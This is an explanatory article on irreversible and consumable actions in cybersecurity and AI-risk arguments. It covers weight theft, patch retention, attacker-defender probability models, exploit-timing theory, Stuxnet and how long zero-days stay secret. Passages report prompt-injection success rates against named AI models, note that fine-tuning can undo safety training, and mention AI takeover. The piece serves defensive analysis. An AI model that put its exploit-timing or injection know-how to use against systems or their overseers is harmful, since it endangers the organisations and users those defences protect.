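# Irreversible and Consumable Actions: Who Gains Permanently in Arguments about AI Risk

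## What makes a gain permanent or used up?

In arguments about security and AI risk, an action is irreversible if the other side cannot undo its result within the time that matters. Someone who reveals a secret at dinner has acted irreversibly, because even if the guests promise to keep quiet, nobody can make them forget it. A consumable, such as a match, is a means that use tends to destroy, so it works only a limited number of times. Consumables in computer security are more like a practical joke, which stops working once the victim has learned from it.

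Many arguments about AI risk draw conclusions about who gains in the long run from assumptions about what lasts, what runs out, or both. When a software company repairs a flaw in its program, the repair stays in place. A spy agency with a secret way into that program loses it once a victim notices. If a thief copies an AI model, the developer cannot get the copy back. Some writers hold that humanity could not recover from a successful takeover by AI systems, and so would get no second chance to prevent one.

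An irreversible step is worrying when there is a real chance that it will go wrong, not merely because it is irreversible. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, gives the example of a sip from a newly bought bottle of water. If the bottle contains a deadly poison, the drinker will never learn from the mistake, but the chance of poison is so small that the sip is no problem.

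### Flaws, fixes and ways in

Suppose a popular make of door lock springs open when someone pushes in a bent wire at a certain angle. The weakness in the lock is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in a system that lets someone make it do what its owner forbids. The wire, together with the knowledge of how to hold it, is an *exploit*, a working way to take advantage of a vulnerability. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists more than a dozen definitions of *vulnerability*, one of which covers only "a known weakness". A definition that includes unknown flaws is more useful where secrecy is at issue, since a lock can have a flaw that nobody has found.

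If the lockmaker has not issued a fix, usually because it has not heard of the trick, the flaw is a *zero-day*. The name comes from the "zero days" a software provider has had to repair the flaw (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Sending out a redesigned cylinder is like issuing a *patch*, a change to software that removes a vulnerability.

The *patch gap* is the time between the publication of a patch and its installation on a given machine. Large organisations are slow to install updates because an update can break the system it is meant to protect, so they test it first, according to Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*. The delay has become more dangerous. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reported that AI is shortening the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation,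 and that organisations may now have only hours to install a fix.

The *attack surface* of a system is the set of all possible attacks on it. NICCS's *Explore Terms*, a US government glossary, refers to the "ways in which an adversary can enter a system". For a house, these include the front door, the windows, the cellar hatch and the spare key a neighbour keeps. A *threat model* states who might attack, with what means, against what, and what the defender can do. A householder who fears passing burglars will buy a better lock, while one who fears a relative with a key needs to change the lock or talk to the relative.

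Repairs can also come undone. A roofer mends a leak, and a year later an electrician drills through the mended spot to fit an aerial. The roofer did the job properly; what failed was *retention*, the condition that later changes do not destroy protection once gained. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, state it exactly for an AI system that its defender tests and repairs in rounds. Let $X_t$ be the attack surface in round $t$, and $D_t$ the set of attacks against which the defence is then effective. The attacks still open to an adversary are

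$$V_t = X_t \setminus D_t,$$

that is, everything in the attack surface that the defence does not cover. Retention is the requirement that $D_t \subseteq D_{t+1}$: whatever the defence stops in one round, it also stops in the next. Majumdar and Chavan keep this apart from the requirement that a repair works in the first place. They also point out that a defender may keep an old test on file long after the system has begun to fail it again.

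Under this formula, a defender can lose ground in two ways. $D_t$ may shrink, as with the roof, or $X_t$ may grow while every old repair holds, as when the owner of a well-locked house builds an extension with a new door. AI systems are prone to both. Further training can disrupt a model's safety training, and a model that accepts longer inputs is open to attacks that would not fit in shorter ones.

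### Terms for AI models

*Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Copying them is like photographing a restaurant's complete recipe book. The photographer can then cook every dish and change any of them, and the restaurant may not notice because it still has its own copy. With an *open-weight model*, anyone may download the weights.

*Fine-tuning* is the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. A *trained refusal* is a model's learned habit of declining harmful requests. A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model do what its safeguards should prevent. Similarly, a barman who has learned to turn away drunken customers might still serve one who says the drink is for a friend.

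A *decisive strategic advantage* is a position from which an AI, or a group of AIs, would succeed in disempowering humanity if it tried. An AI can have this advantage without ever using it, just as a majority shareholder can have the power to dismiss the whole board without ever calling a vote. *Option value* is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. A traveller who pays extra for a refundable ticket, for example, is buying option value.

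### Result and means

Irreversibility is a property of an action's result, and consumability is a property of its means. Every action has both, so an action can be irreversible, consumable, both or neither, even though the two words can sound like opposites.

| | The means survives use | Use destroys the means |
|---|---|---|
| The result lasts | A spy steals documents through a flaw that the victim leaves unpatched, and keeps both the documents and the way in | A thief uses a zero-day to copy model weights, and keeps the copy but loses the exploit |
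| The other side can undo the result | An attacker floods a website with traffic; service returns when the flood stops, and the attacker can send another | Saboteurs use several zero-days to damage machines, and the owner repairs the machines and closes the flaws |

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) describes years of spying by the Chinese army on defence and industrial targets. Victims often discovered the spying, but it continued because many of them had not kept up with patches for known vulnerabilities. Discovery therefore does not use up an exploit unless someone acts on the discovery.

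The sabotage case is Stuxnet, a computer worm that used four zero-day exploits to infect the control system of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and temporarily disabled 1,000 of its 5,000 centrifuges. According to Axelrod and Iliev, Iran seems to have repaired the damage within two months, so the attackers used up scarce exploits for a temporary result. Even in this case, the exploits were not used up immediately, because Stuxnet escaped detection for 17 months.

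Consumability is a matter of degree. Hall (2017), in a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, points out that victims must detect a cyberattack before they can patch the flaw it used, so a cyberweapon may work more than once, contrary to the common view. Axelrod and Iliev measure consumability with two probabilities. The *Stealth* of a means is the chance that it will still work in the next period if its owner uses it now, and its *Persistence* is the chance that it will still work if the owner holds back. The wider the gap between them, the more the owner loses by using the means once. Milk has low Persistence because it goes off whether or not anyone opens the carton, so "perishable" describes it better than "consumable". An exploit can be both perishable and consumable, because someone else may find and report the flaw while its owner waits.

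Consumables also exist outside software. In September 2010 China, which then controlled 97% of the world's rare-earth exports, abruptly stopped them during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. Japan released the captain within three days. Importing countries then invested in production elsewhere, and Axelrod and Iliev concluded that China could not coerce them in the same way again. That now looks too strong, since China restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025 and foreign manufacturers again ran short. An action that depends on the victim being unprepared can work again if the victim's precautions fall behind.

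### A spent exploit and a permanent copy

In the theft of model weights, the two properties have opposite effects. At the start, the thief has a zero-day in the software that guards a developer's servers. The developer has the only copy of the weights and does not know about the flaw. The thief breaks in, copies the weights and leaves. Some days later, the developer notices odd traffic in its records, traces it to the flaw and alerts the software's maker, which issues a patch.

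The exploit no longer works against the developer or anyone else who installs the patch, so the thief has also lost the chance to use it for other break-ins. But the patch does not affect the stolen copy of the model. The thief can still run it, alter it and pass it on, however well the developer repairs its own servers.

If the thief had used the same exploit to deface the developer's website, the staff could have restored the pages from a backup that evening. The thief would have used up a valuable exploit for almost nothing, and the exchange would have favoured the developer. The exploit is equally consumable in both cases. This limits how many attacks the thief can make with it, but how much each attack harms the victim depends largely on whether the result can be reversed. Counting only the exploits that attackers have lost leaves out that harm. And if the developer never notices the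 theft, the thief keeps both the exploit and the copy.

### Permanent for whom, for how long and for what

A claim that some gain is permanent is incomplete until it names an actor, a period and a purpose.

A patch protects only the machines that have it, and a change to an AI model likewise affects only the copies that receive it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it for all users at once, but someone who has downloaded the weights can keep the old version for as long as they like. This is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes model risks as spreading "irreversibly once weights are released", and why *Beyond the Binary* (2026) refers to "permanent and widely distributed access". Neither the developer nor governments can reverse the release. A holder can delete their own copy, but this helps little when there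 are thousands of others.

The relevant period can be short. If a burglar needs five minutes and jams the alarm for ten, the alarm's later recovery doesn't affect the burglary. Stuxnet's damage could be reversed within a year but not within a week. Iran also lost time that repairs could not recover, probably about six months by Axelrod and Iliev's estimate. A patch lasts only until a later change undoes it, so its permanence depends on how reliably it is retained.

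Whether a gain is permanent also depends on its purpose. A stolen model keeps working as well as it did on the day of the theft, so the gain is permanent if the thief only wanted a working model. But if the thief wanted a lead over competitors, that lead shrinks with each new model they release and disappears once anyone can download an equally good one. Similarly, a patch is a permanent gain only against the flaws it actually fixes. In one round of the experiments in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), a test confirmed that the defender's patch had stopped the original exploit, but the attacker then read the patch and got in again.

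### Two slogans

Two sayings about attack and defence recur in this field, and they point in opposite directions.

An attacker needs to succeed only once. The defender has to stop every attempt, so more attempts and more time favour the attacker.

When the defender notices an attack, they fix the weakness it exploited. The fix lasts and the attacker can no longer use that exploit, so more attempts and more time favour the defender.

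The saying about the single success comes from older computer security and now appears in writing on AI. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the security of AI systems that act on their own, describes a fundamental asymmetry in which an attacking agent needs only one overlooked case, while the defence must secure every possible path. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) disputes how much follows from this. It reports that attack and defence were nearly equal in contests where AI agents faced live opponents and scored points for keeping their services running, though it limits the finding to that setting.

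Both sayings can appear in a single text. *The zero-days are numbered*, by Firefox's maker Mozilla, grants that attackers "only need to find one chink in the armor", but also explains that browser makers have long tried to make exploits so expensive that attackers hesitate to burn one on a minor target. These remarks are consistent because the first concerns what one successful attack achieves, and the second concerns what the attacker has left for the next.

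But each saying makes assumptions that may be false in a given case. One success is enough only if its result is serious and the defender cannot undo it in time, which may be true of a copied model but is not true of a defaced website. The saying about lasting fixes assumes that the victim notices the attack, that later changes don't undo the fix, and that a fix exists. But *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) points out that many of the best-known vulnerabilities of AI systems have no known fix. An attacker may therefore be able to use one of them again the next day, even if the defender saw the first attack.

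## How do lasting fixes and repeated attacks change the odds?

An attacker who can keep trying has much better odds than any single attempt suggests. Suppose that each attempt, or round, succeeds with probability $p$, whatever happened before. The attacker fails in one round with probability $1-p$ and in all of $n$ rounds with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

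If $p$ is 1%, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is about 63% after 100 rounds. After 1,000 rounds, only about one attacker in 23,000 would have failed every time.

But $p$ stays the same only if the defender learns nothing. Suppose instead that the defender repairs something after every round, so that the attacker's chance falls by a tenth each time, from 1% to 0.9%, then 0.81% and so on. However long this list gets, its sum never exceeds 10%, and the attacker's overall chance levels off at about 9.5%. Even with unlimited time, this attacker will probably never succeed. Slower repairs help much less:

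| Attacker's chance in each round | Success within 10 rounds | Within 100 | Within 1,000 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Certain |
| Starts at 1%, falls by a hundredth each round | 9.2% | 47% | 63% | 63% |
| Starts at 1%, falls by a tenth each round | 6.3% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |

The attacker's long-run prospects depend on the sum of its chances in each round, where each is the chance of success in that round if all earlier attempts have failed. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If the chance of rain is 10% on Saturday and 20% on Sunday, the chance of rain at some point in the weekend is at most 30%. In the same way, the attacker's overall chance of success is at most the sum of its chances, so a small sum makes success unlikely. A large sum makes success likely. Because $1-p$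 is never more than $e^{-p}$, an attacker whose chances add up to $S$ fails every time with probability at most $e^{-S}$. If the sum grows without limit, this bound goes to zero and the attacker is certain to succeed eventually.

A fall in the attacker's chance of success each round is not always enough to protect the defender. If the chance in each round is 1% divided by the round number, the sum of the chances grows without limit. But it grows so slowly that the attacker would need about $10^{30}$ rounds to have an even chance of succeeding, so in practice the defender has little to fear.

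Real attempts don't follow the constant-$p$ formula exactly. One example is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives success rates for one attempt and for 15. Against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the rate rose from 0.2% to 2.0%, below the 3% that the formula predicts. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it rose from 3.1% to 20.0%, below the predicted 38%.

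The gap can be even wider. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. A single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, which by the formula implies a 99% chance of at least one success within 24 attempts. The actual rate was only 78.6% after 200 attempts. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

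A likely reason is that an average success rate mixes easy targets with hard ones. Suppose there are ten doors, two of which open on half of all tries while the other eight never open. One try at a random door succeeds 10% of the time, but no number of tries at that door raises the chance above 20%. Extrapolating from the average therefore overestimates a persistent attacker's chance of success. An attacker who learns from each failure raises $p$, which pushes the error toward underestimation.

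### How long it takes to close every hole

Majumdar and Chavan calculate how long a defender needs to close every hole in a system. In the simplest version of their model, the attack surface is a fixed set of $N$ possible attacks. In each round the defender tests the system and repairs what the tests have found. The model makes three assumptions:

- Repair is effective: if the tests find an open attack in one round, the defence stops it by the next.
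- The defender retains every repair.
- Discovery is persistent: as long as an attack remains open, each round of tests has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of finding it, whatever has happened so far.

Let $T$ be the first round in which no attack is open. Then

$$P(T>t)\le N(1-\varepsilon)^t.$$

The proof starts with a single attack, which the tests miss in each round with probability at most $1-\varepsilon$. If they find it, the defender closes it, and retention means that it never reopens. It is therefore still open after $t$ rounds with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^t$. The probability that at least one of the $N$ attacks is still open is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, which is at most $N(1-\varepsilon)^t$. This holds even if the attacks are not independent. The bound shrinks to zero as $t$ grows, so the defender is certain to close every attack eventually.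 Majumdar and Chavan also provide a computer-checked version of the proof.

Suppose there are 1,000 attacks and each round has a 1% chance of finding any given one. To be 95% sure of having closed them all, the defender needs at most

$$\frac{\ln(1000/0.05)}{0.01}\approx 990.3,$$

or 991 whole rounds. (This uses a convenient approximation; the bound itself falls below 5% at round 986.) For a single attack, the same calculation gives 300 rounds. A thousand times as many attacks therefore take only about 3.3 times as long, because the defender looks for all of them at once. The chance of discovery matters more. If it is 0.5% instead of 1%, the number of rounds doubles to 1,981.

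Two of the assumptions can be weaker. First, the chance of finding an attack may fall over time, provided that the chances still add up to infinity. The same condition makes a persistent attacker certain to succeed. A good testing tool is therefore not enough if the defender uses it ever more rarely. Second, a testing method can miss some attacks if another method can find them. Suppose automated tests take nine rounds in ten and can never produce a certain attack, while human testers take the remaining round and find it 5% of the time. The chance of discovery is then 0.5% per round.

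Repairs may also fail. If a repair works with probability $r$ once the tests have found the flaw, $\varepsilon r$ replaces $\varepsilon$, provided that failed repairs don't damage earlier ones. A defender whose repairs work half the time needs about twice as many rounds.

In practice, $r$ may be low. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* found that a first repair seldom held against an AI attacker that could adapt to it. Many known flaws also go unrepaired. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) proposes that organisations track the share of identified vulnerabilities they have fixed. The unfixed ones include flaws that an organisation chooses to leave in a product it releases. For these flaws $r$ is zero, and more testing will not help.

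Even if every assumption behind the result holds, the attacker may get in before the defender finishes. Suppose the attacker starts with a 1% chance per round, and this chance shrinks in proportion to the number of attacks still open. If the defender closes 1% of those each round, the middle row of the table gives the attacker's chances. The defender eventually closes every attack, but the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at some point. Majumdar and Chavan note that learning from real incidents has a similar limit, since it can prevent a repeat but not the first harm. If that harm is irreversible, making the early repairs quickly matters more than eventually repairing everything.

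### One repair for a family of attacks

So far each repair has stopped only one attack, but many attacks exploit the same weakness. If a hundred differently worded prompts succeed because an AI assistant trusts the documents it reads, changing how it handles documents may stop all of them.

Majumdar and Chavan compare the two kinds of repair in a simple setting, where each round samples one attack at random from all $N$. Suppose that $N$ is 1,000 and that each repair stops only the attack sampled. When $k$ attacks remain open, a sample hits one of them with probability $k/N$, so the next repair takes $N/k$ samples on average. The expected total is

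$$N\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\cdots+\frac1N\right),$$

which is about 7,485 samples. The first 500 repairs take only 693 of these, while the very last takes 1,000 on its own, because almost every sample hits something the defender has already fixed.

Now suppose the same 1,000 attacks fall into 50 families of 20, and one repair closes a whole family. The sum runs over families, with 50 in place of $N$, and the expected number of samples the defender needs falls by a factor of 33, to about 225. The number of repairs falls only by a factor of 20. The number of samples falls further because the long wait for the last few attacks also shrinks.

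The defender's gain depends on the tests reaching every family of attacks. If only one sample in 1,000 hits a family, the defender will need 1,000 samples on average to find that one family, however many attacks the repair would stop. The gain also depends on the repair covering the whole family, which is hard to confirm from a few examples.

### New attacks and lapsed fixes

Majumdar and Chavan prove that when the attack surface grows without end, the defence eventually covers each attack, provided that repairs are effective and lasting and that each attack has some fixed minimum chance of discovery once it becomes possible. But there may never be a round in which the defence covers all attacks at the same time.

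This is possible, though it sounds contradictory. Suppose a clerk receives two letters every day and answers one, always the oldest. The clerk answers letter number 500 on day 500, and every other letter also gets an answer eventually. But the pile of unanswered letters grows by one each day, so it holds 500 letters on the evening of day 500. A burglar who wants to steal an unanswered letter can be sure of finding one. An attacker is in the same position, since any open attack will do.

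This also explains why the theorem is consistent with A. Vassilev's result, which Majumdar and Chavan discuss, that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every possible attack on an AI system. A defence that keeps changing may always be incomplete and still eventually address each attack.

The backlog of usable flaws need not grow forever. *Core Collapse* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes a system in which new flaws arrive at a rate $\nu$ and defenders fix a proportion $\alpha$ of the open ones in each period. The number of open flaws settles at $\nu/\alpha$. For example, if ten flaws arrive each month and defenders fix a fifth of the open ones each month, the number settles at 50, where arrivals and repairs balance. Fixing a larger share lowers the number, but the number cannot reach zero while new flaws keep arriving. The paper presents this model as a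 way to think about the problem, because nobody can measure the two rates cleanly.

Lapsed fixes have a similar effect even if the surface doesn't grow. Majumdar and Chavan leave imperfect retention to future work, so the following is only an illustration. Let each attack be either open or closed. In each round, the defender finds and closes an open attack with probability $\varepsilon$, and a closed one reopens with probability $\rho$ because some later change has broken its fix. If $u_t$ is the expected share of attacks open in round $t$, then

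$$u_{t+1}=(1-\varepsilon)u_t+\rho(1-u_t).$$

The share stops changing when as many attacks reopen as close, which happens at

$$u=\frac{\rho}{\rho+\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$ as before and $\rho=0.001$, a fix lasts 1,000 rounds on average. Even so, the share of attacks that are open settles at about 9%, which is about 91 out of 1,000 attacks. At round 991, a defender with perfect retention would be 95% sure of having none open, while this defender would still have about 91.

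Only the ratio of the two rates matters, so making fixes last twice as long helps as much as finding flaws twice as fast. To get the average below one open attack in 1,000, the defender would need either fixes that last about 100,000 rounds or testing that is 100 times as effective. The second option is impossible here because $\varepsilon$ would have to rise from 1% to essentially 100%.

Lapses also restore the attacker's advantage from persistence. If the attacker has a 1% chance of success per round when everything is open, and this chance is proportional to the share still open, then with lapses it stops falling at about 0.09%. That gives the attacker a 60% chance of success over each further 1,000 rounds. The sum of the chances has no limit, so the attacker eventually succeeds, as in the top row of the table.

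### One hole against all holes

The saying that an attacker needs to succeed only once implies that the attacker wins this contest almost regardless of what the defender does. Ross Anderson put numbers on this argument in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). In his example, Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to steal the British Army's list of informers in Belfast. Brian has to find the bugs in the army's software first. The software has a million bugs, and a tester needs a billion hours on average to find any particular one. Paddy can test for 1,000 hours a year, and Brian, who has a large staff, can test for ten million.

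In a year, Paddy, the attacker, finds one bug, while Brian, the defender, finds about 10,000 using 10,000 times the resources. Brian's bugs are only 1% of the total, so he has probably missed the one Paddy found, and Paddy can still use it to attack. At this pace, Brian would need about 69 years to have an even chance of finding any particular bug. (Anderson's text gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, but the hours he states imply the lower figures used here, which make his argument stronger.)

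The result depends on Brian finding only a small fraction of the vulnerabilities. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models what happens as both sides search harder. Suppose a program has 1,000 vulnerabilities, and each side finds its own random selection. If both find 100, the attacker will on average have 90 that the defender has missed. If both find 500, that number rises to 250, so more searching has made things worse for the defender. But it falls back to 90 if both find 900, and to zero if both find all 1,000. Paddy and Brian are at the low end of this range, where the defender rarely finds the same vulnerabilities as the attacker.

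Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that no new vulnerabilities appear, and their model treats a flaw as useless to the attacker as soon as the defender has found it. Slow repair or frequent new code would therefore weaken the defender's position. But if both sides use similar tools, they may tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. Whether any of this is enough to protect a real defender depends on how many bugs real programs contain and how quickly programmers add more.

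Instead of finding holes one at a time, the defender can rule out whole categories of attack without understanding each one, as *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, an online essay about defending against dangerous AI, points out. In *formal verification*, for example, programmers prove mathematically that software has certain properties, and the proof covers every input, including ones that no tester would think of. Anderson likewise suggested that if half of the dangerous bugs are stack overflows, in which a program writes more data into a section of memory than it can hold, a new compiler (the tool that turns a programmer's text into a working program) might remove them all. Anderson also suggested making the security-critical part of a system small enough for someone to find all its bugs.

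A defender can also remove the connections that an attack needs. If 100 computers can all reach each other, there are 4,950 connections to watch. Dividing them into ten groups of ten, with a single link between each pair of groups, leaves 495. The Cloud Security Alliance argues that such boundaries help more than racing to install patches, because they remove many routes at once.

The routes also differ greatly in how likely they are to succeed. In one of its examples, a direct attack on a company's database has a one in a billion chance of success, while an attack through a developer's home computer has a 0.045% chance. Further work on the database would barely reduce the total risk, but removing the route through the home computer would cut it by a factor of 450,000. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how a defender who cannot block every route may still remove most of the risk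 by blocking those most likely to succeed.

This is a good reply to Anderson's argument, though it works better for some systems than for others. Cloud Security Alliance points out that forgotten exceptions can reopen a route the defender thought was closed, so boundaries, like patches, can be hard to keep in place. Old software often cannot benefit at all, because rewriting it would break the programs that depend on it. Schneier holds that developers cannot prevent prompt injection in general, even though they are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

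The argument also leaves out what happens after the attacker gets in. Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, observes that the defender needs to notice only one sign of an intruder to start responding. The formula for repeated attempts then works against the attacker. An intruder who must take 20 steps, each with a 5% chance of setting off an alarm, will set one off about 64% of the time. Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, concludes that good monitoring forces attackers to be perfect. Gaynor also thinks defenders should aim to make an attack cost more than it is worth, which doesn't require fixing every vulnerability.

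How much an alarm helps depends on when it goes off and what the intruder wants. If Paddy needs a month inside the army's network to find the list of informers, Brian has a month to notice him. But if Paddy can copy the list within an hour, Brian may discover the break-in the next morning and close the hole for good, and the IRA will still have the names.

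## When does an attacker use a secret exploit, and when save it?

Axelrod and Iliev's 2014 model calculates how much must be at stake before using a secret exploit is better than saving it. They compare the choice to that of an intelligence service with a double agent in the enemy's headquarters, who can be used to pass on one great lie. Using the agent on a trivial matter would be foolish, but if the service waits too long, the enemy may unmask the agent first.

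If each period is a year, the exploit lasts until next year with probability $S$ (its Stealth) if its owner uses it now, and $P$ (its Persistence) if not. The stakes ($s$) are what the owner would gain by using it today. The owner knows today's stakes, but for later years knows only how likely each level is. A discount factor ($w$) of 0.9 means that a gain next year counts for 90% of the same gain today. The owner chooses a threshold ($T$) and uses the exploit whenever the stakes reach it. The value of the exploit is then

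$$V=\Pr(s\ge T)\,(G(T)+wSV)+(1-\Pr(s\ge T))\,wPV.$$

If the stakes reach the threshold this year, the owner gains $G(T)$ on average and still has a working exploit next year with probability $S$. If they don't, the owner gains nothing now but still has a working exploit next year with probability $P$. $V$ appears on both sides because an exploit that survives will be worth as much next year as it is today, apart from the discount.

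### Waiting for a high roll

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate the model with a die. Each year's stakes are the result of one roll, $w$ is 0.9, and using the exploit halves its chance of survival, so $S=P/2$. Suppose $P$ is 0.8 and the owner attacks on a roll of 3 or more. That happens in two years out of three, with an average gain of 4.5, so

$$V=\tfrac23(4.5+0.36V)+\tfrac13(0.72V)=3+0.48V,$$

which gives a value of about 5.77. Repeating the calculation for other thresholds shows which one is best (in bold):

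| Owner attacks on a roll of | Value if $P=0.1$ | Value if $P=0.8$ | Value if $P=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | **3.66** | 5.47 | 6.36 |
| 2 or more | 3.52 | 5.75 | 7.02 |
| 3 or more | 3.19 | **5.77** | 7.50 |
| 4 or more | 2.68 | 5.43 | **7.69** |
| 5 or more | 1.98 | 4.58 | 7.33 |
| 6 | 1.09 | 2.94 | 5.71 |

An owner whose exploit will probably stop working within the year should use it on any roll. If the exploit would last forever unused, the owner should wait for at least a 4.

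A short calculation explains the pattern. Using the exploit is worth $s+wSV$, and saving it is worth $wPV$, so an attack pays when

$$s\ge w(P-S)V.$$

The right-hand side is the future value the owner expects to lose by using the exploit now. It is about 0.16 when $P$ is 0.1, 2.08 when $P$ is 0.8 and 3.46 when $P$ is 1, so the best thresholds are 1, 3 and 4 respectively.

Stealth has the opposite effect on timing. With $P$ fixed at 0.8, the best threshold is 3 if $S$ is 0.1 but only 1 if $S$ is 0.8, because the owner keeps the exploit when nobody notices the attack.

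When to use an exploit also depends on how much the stakes vary. A criminal who sells stolen card numbers earns about the same every week and has no reason to wait. In international politics, a few crises matter far more than everything else. If the six faces of the die represent stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the owner of an exploit with a Persistence of 0.8 should wait for a roll of 4 instead of 3. Axelrod and Iliev therefore warn defenders not to judge their security by what happens in quiet times, since an attacker may be saving its exploits for a crisis.

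### Stuxnet and Saudi Aramco

Stuxnet fits the model well. The worm needed four zero-days, so Axelrod and Iliev think its Persistence was probably low. (If each had an independent 90% chance of lasting the year, the chance of all four lasting would be only 66%.) Its Stealth was good, because it sped up some centrifuges in short bursts that damaged them without destroying them, hid the changes from the control panel and erased itself afterwards. The stakes were also high, because delaying Iran's nuclear programme was worth much more before Iran could build a weapon than after. All of this favours early use, and the attackers apparently used the worm as soon as they could.

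Shortly after Stuxnet became public, Iran attacked the oil company Saudi Aramco. The attack spread to 30,000 workstations but did not reach the company's critical systems, which were on isolated networks. Aramco noticed the attack promptly and finished cleaning up within four days. An attacker would normally save an attack with such poor Stealth until the stakes were high. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that they were high here, because Iran presumably wanted to show audiences at home and abroad that it would not stay passive. Mistakes in the attacking program also suggested that Iran had acted in haste.

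But this kind of explanation can be given for any early strike, by inferring afterwards that the stakes must have been high. Axelrod and Iliev put no numbers on their cases that could show otherwise. Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, call the stakes "too poorly defined to be of any use", because every situation seems important in a polarised political climate. They also call the threshold "immeasurable" and object that the model leaves out losses, such as the diplomatic damage to the United States when Germany discovered the bugging of Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone.

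Paulson and Griffin's model subtracts such losses. If gains and losses are constant or shrink steadily, the best choice is to attack now or never. If the gains fluctuate at random, it can be better to wait. For Stuxnet, they find that immediate use is always best when the gains change little from one period to the next, but is best in only about 35% of their simulations when the changes are five times as large.

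Their inputs are hardly easier to measure, though. They choose the figures for Stuxnet by hand, and they conclude that Iran must have expected large or very uncertain gains because it attacked at once. That is much the same reasoning they criticise. A government can't use either model to choose which day to attack, but it can use them to work out how the decision changes when an exploit becomes easier to lose. Paulson and Griffin accept that $S$ and $P$ can be estimated from history.

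### How long zero-days stay secret

In 2017, zero-days appeared to last a long time. *The Life and Times of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Their Exploits*, a study by the US research institute RAND, gave them an average life of 6.9 years. A quarter lasted no more than about 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. After one year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stockpile. That disclosure rate suggests a Persistence of about 0.94, while the average life suggests about 0.87 if the risk is the same every year. With either value, the best threshold in the die game is 3.

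Logan Brown, whose company sold zero-days, disputed these numbers. He told Motherboard, in *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, that the average life was closer to one year and the maximum three. If an exploit faced a constant risk and lasted one year on average, its Persistence would be only 0.37, and its owner should attack on any roll.

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND's collection was small and perhaps unusual. The collection also showed how often flaws became public, whereas critics of government hoarding worry more about how often a hostile agency finds the same flaw and keeps it secret. When that happens, the first government can still use its exploit, at least until the rival's own attack reveals the flaw. But by keeping the flaw open, the first government also leaves its own citizens exposed to the rival.

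Estimates of rediscovery also depend on the period they cover, according to *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr and Ablon, 2017). *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found an overall rediscovery rate of 12.7%, ranging from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android phones. For these two products, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure. People seem to find the same flaws at the same time, perhaps because they use the same methods or look at the same new code.

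AI has made it much more common for several people to find the same bug. Willison (2026) quotes the developer Willy Tarreau, who says that reports to the security list of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in about two years. The list now receives reports of the same bug from two people daily, which Tarreau says "never happened before". According to the kernel's new documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, bugs found with AI surface with several researchers, "often on the same day". Keeping such a bug secret gives little protection if anyone with the same tool can find it. The project now requires people to report these bugs publicly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*.

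Even a hint about a flaw may now be enough to find an exploit. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer who told their AI agents only roughly what a flaw was about, and the agents found an exploit before the public patch was available.

The most detailed figures come from Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*. They had seven AI models search twelve parts of the Windows kernel as it stood in December 2025, without access to the source code or any hint of where to look. The models made 248 valid findings, counting a flaw once for each model that found it. Kim and colleagues then tried the same attacks on the version from September 2026:

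| Type of flaw | Findings | Still worked nine months later |
|---|---|---|
| Lets an attacker run code remotely or gain higher privileges | 64 | 10 (16%) |
| Leaks information | 114 | 50 (44%) |
| Only crashes the machine | 70 | 50 (71%) |

The severe flaws, which an attacker would most want to save, disappeared fastest. In 48 of the 54 severe cases where the attack had stopped working, Microsoft had repaired the flaw itself. At that rate, about 8% of the severe findings would survive a full year, compared with RAND's figure of about 94% for a whole stockpile.

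That comparison exaggerates the change, because it covers only flaws that AI models can find. Of 228 flaws that Microsoft's updates fixed during those nine months, 170 matched none of the models' findings. An attacker whose exploit depends on a flaw that AI tools tend to miss may be able to keep it much longer.

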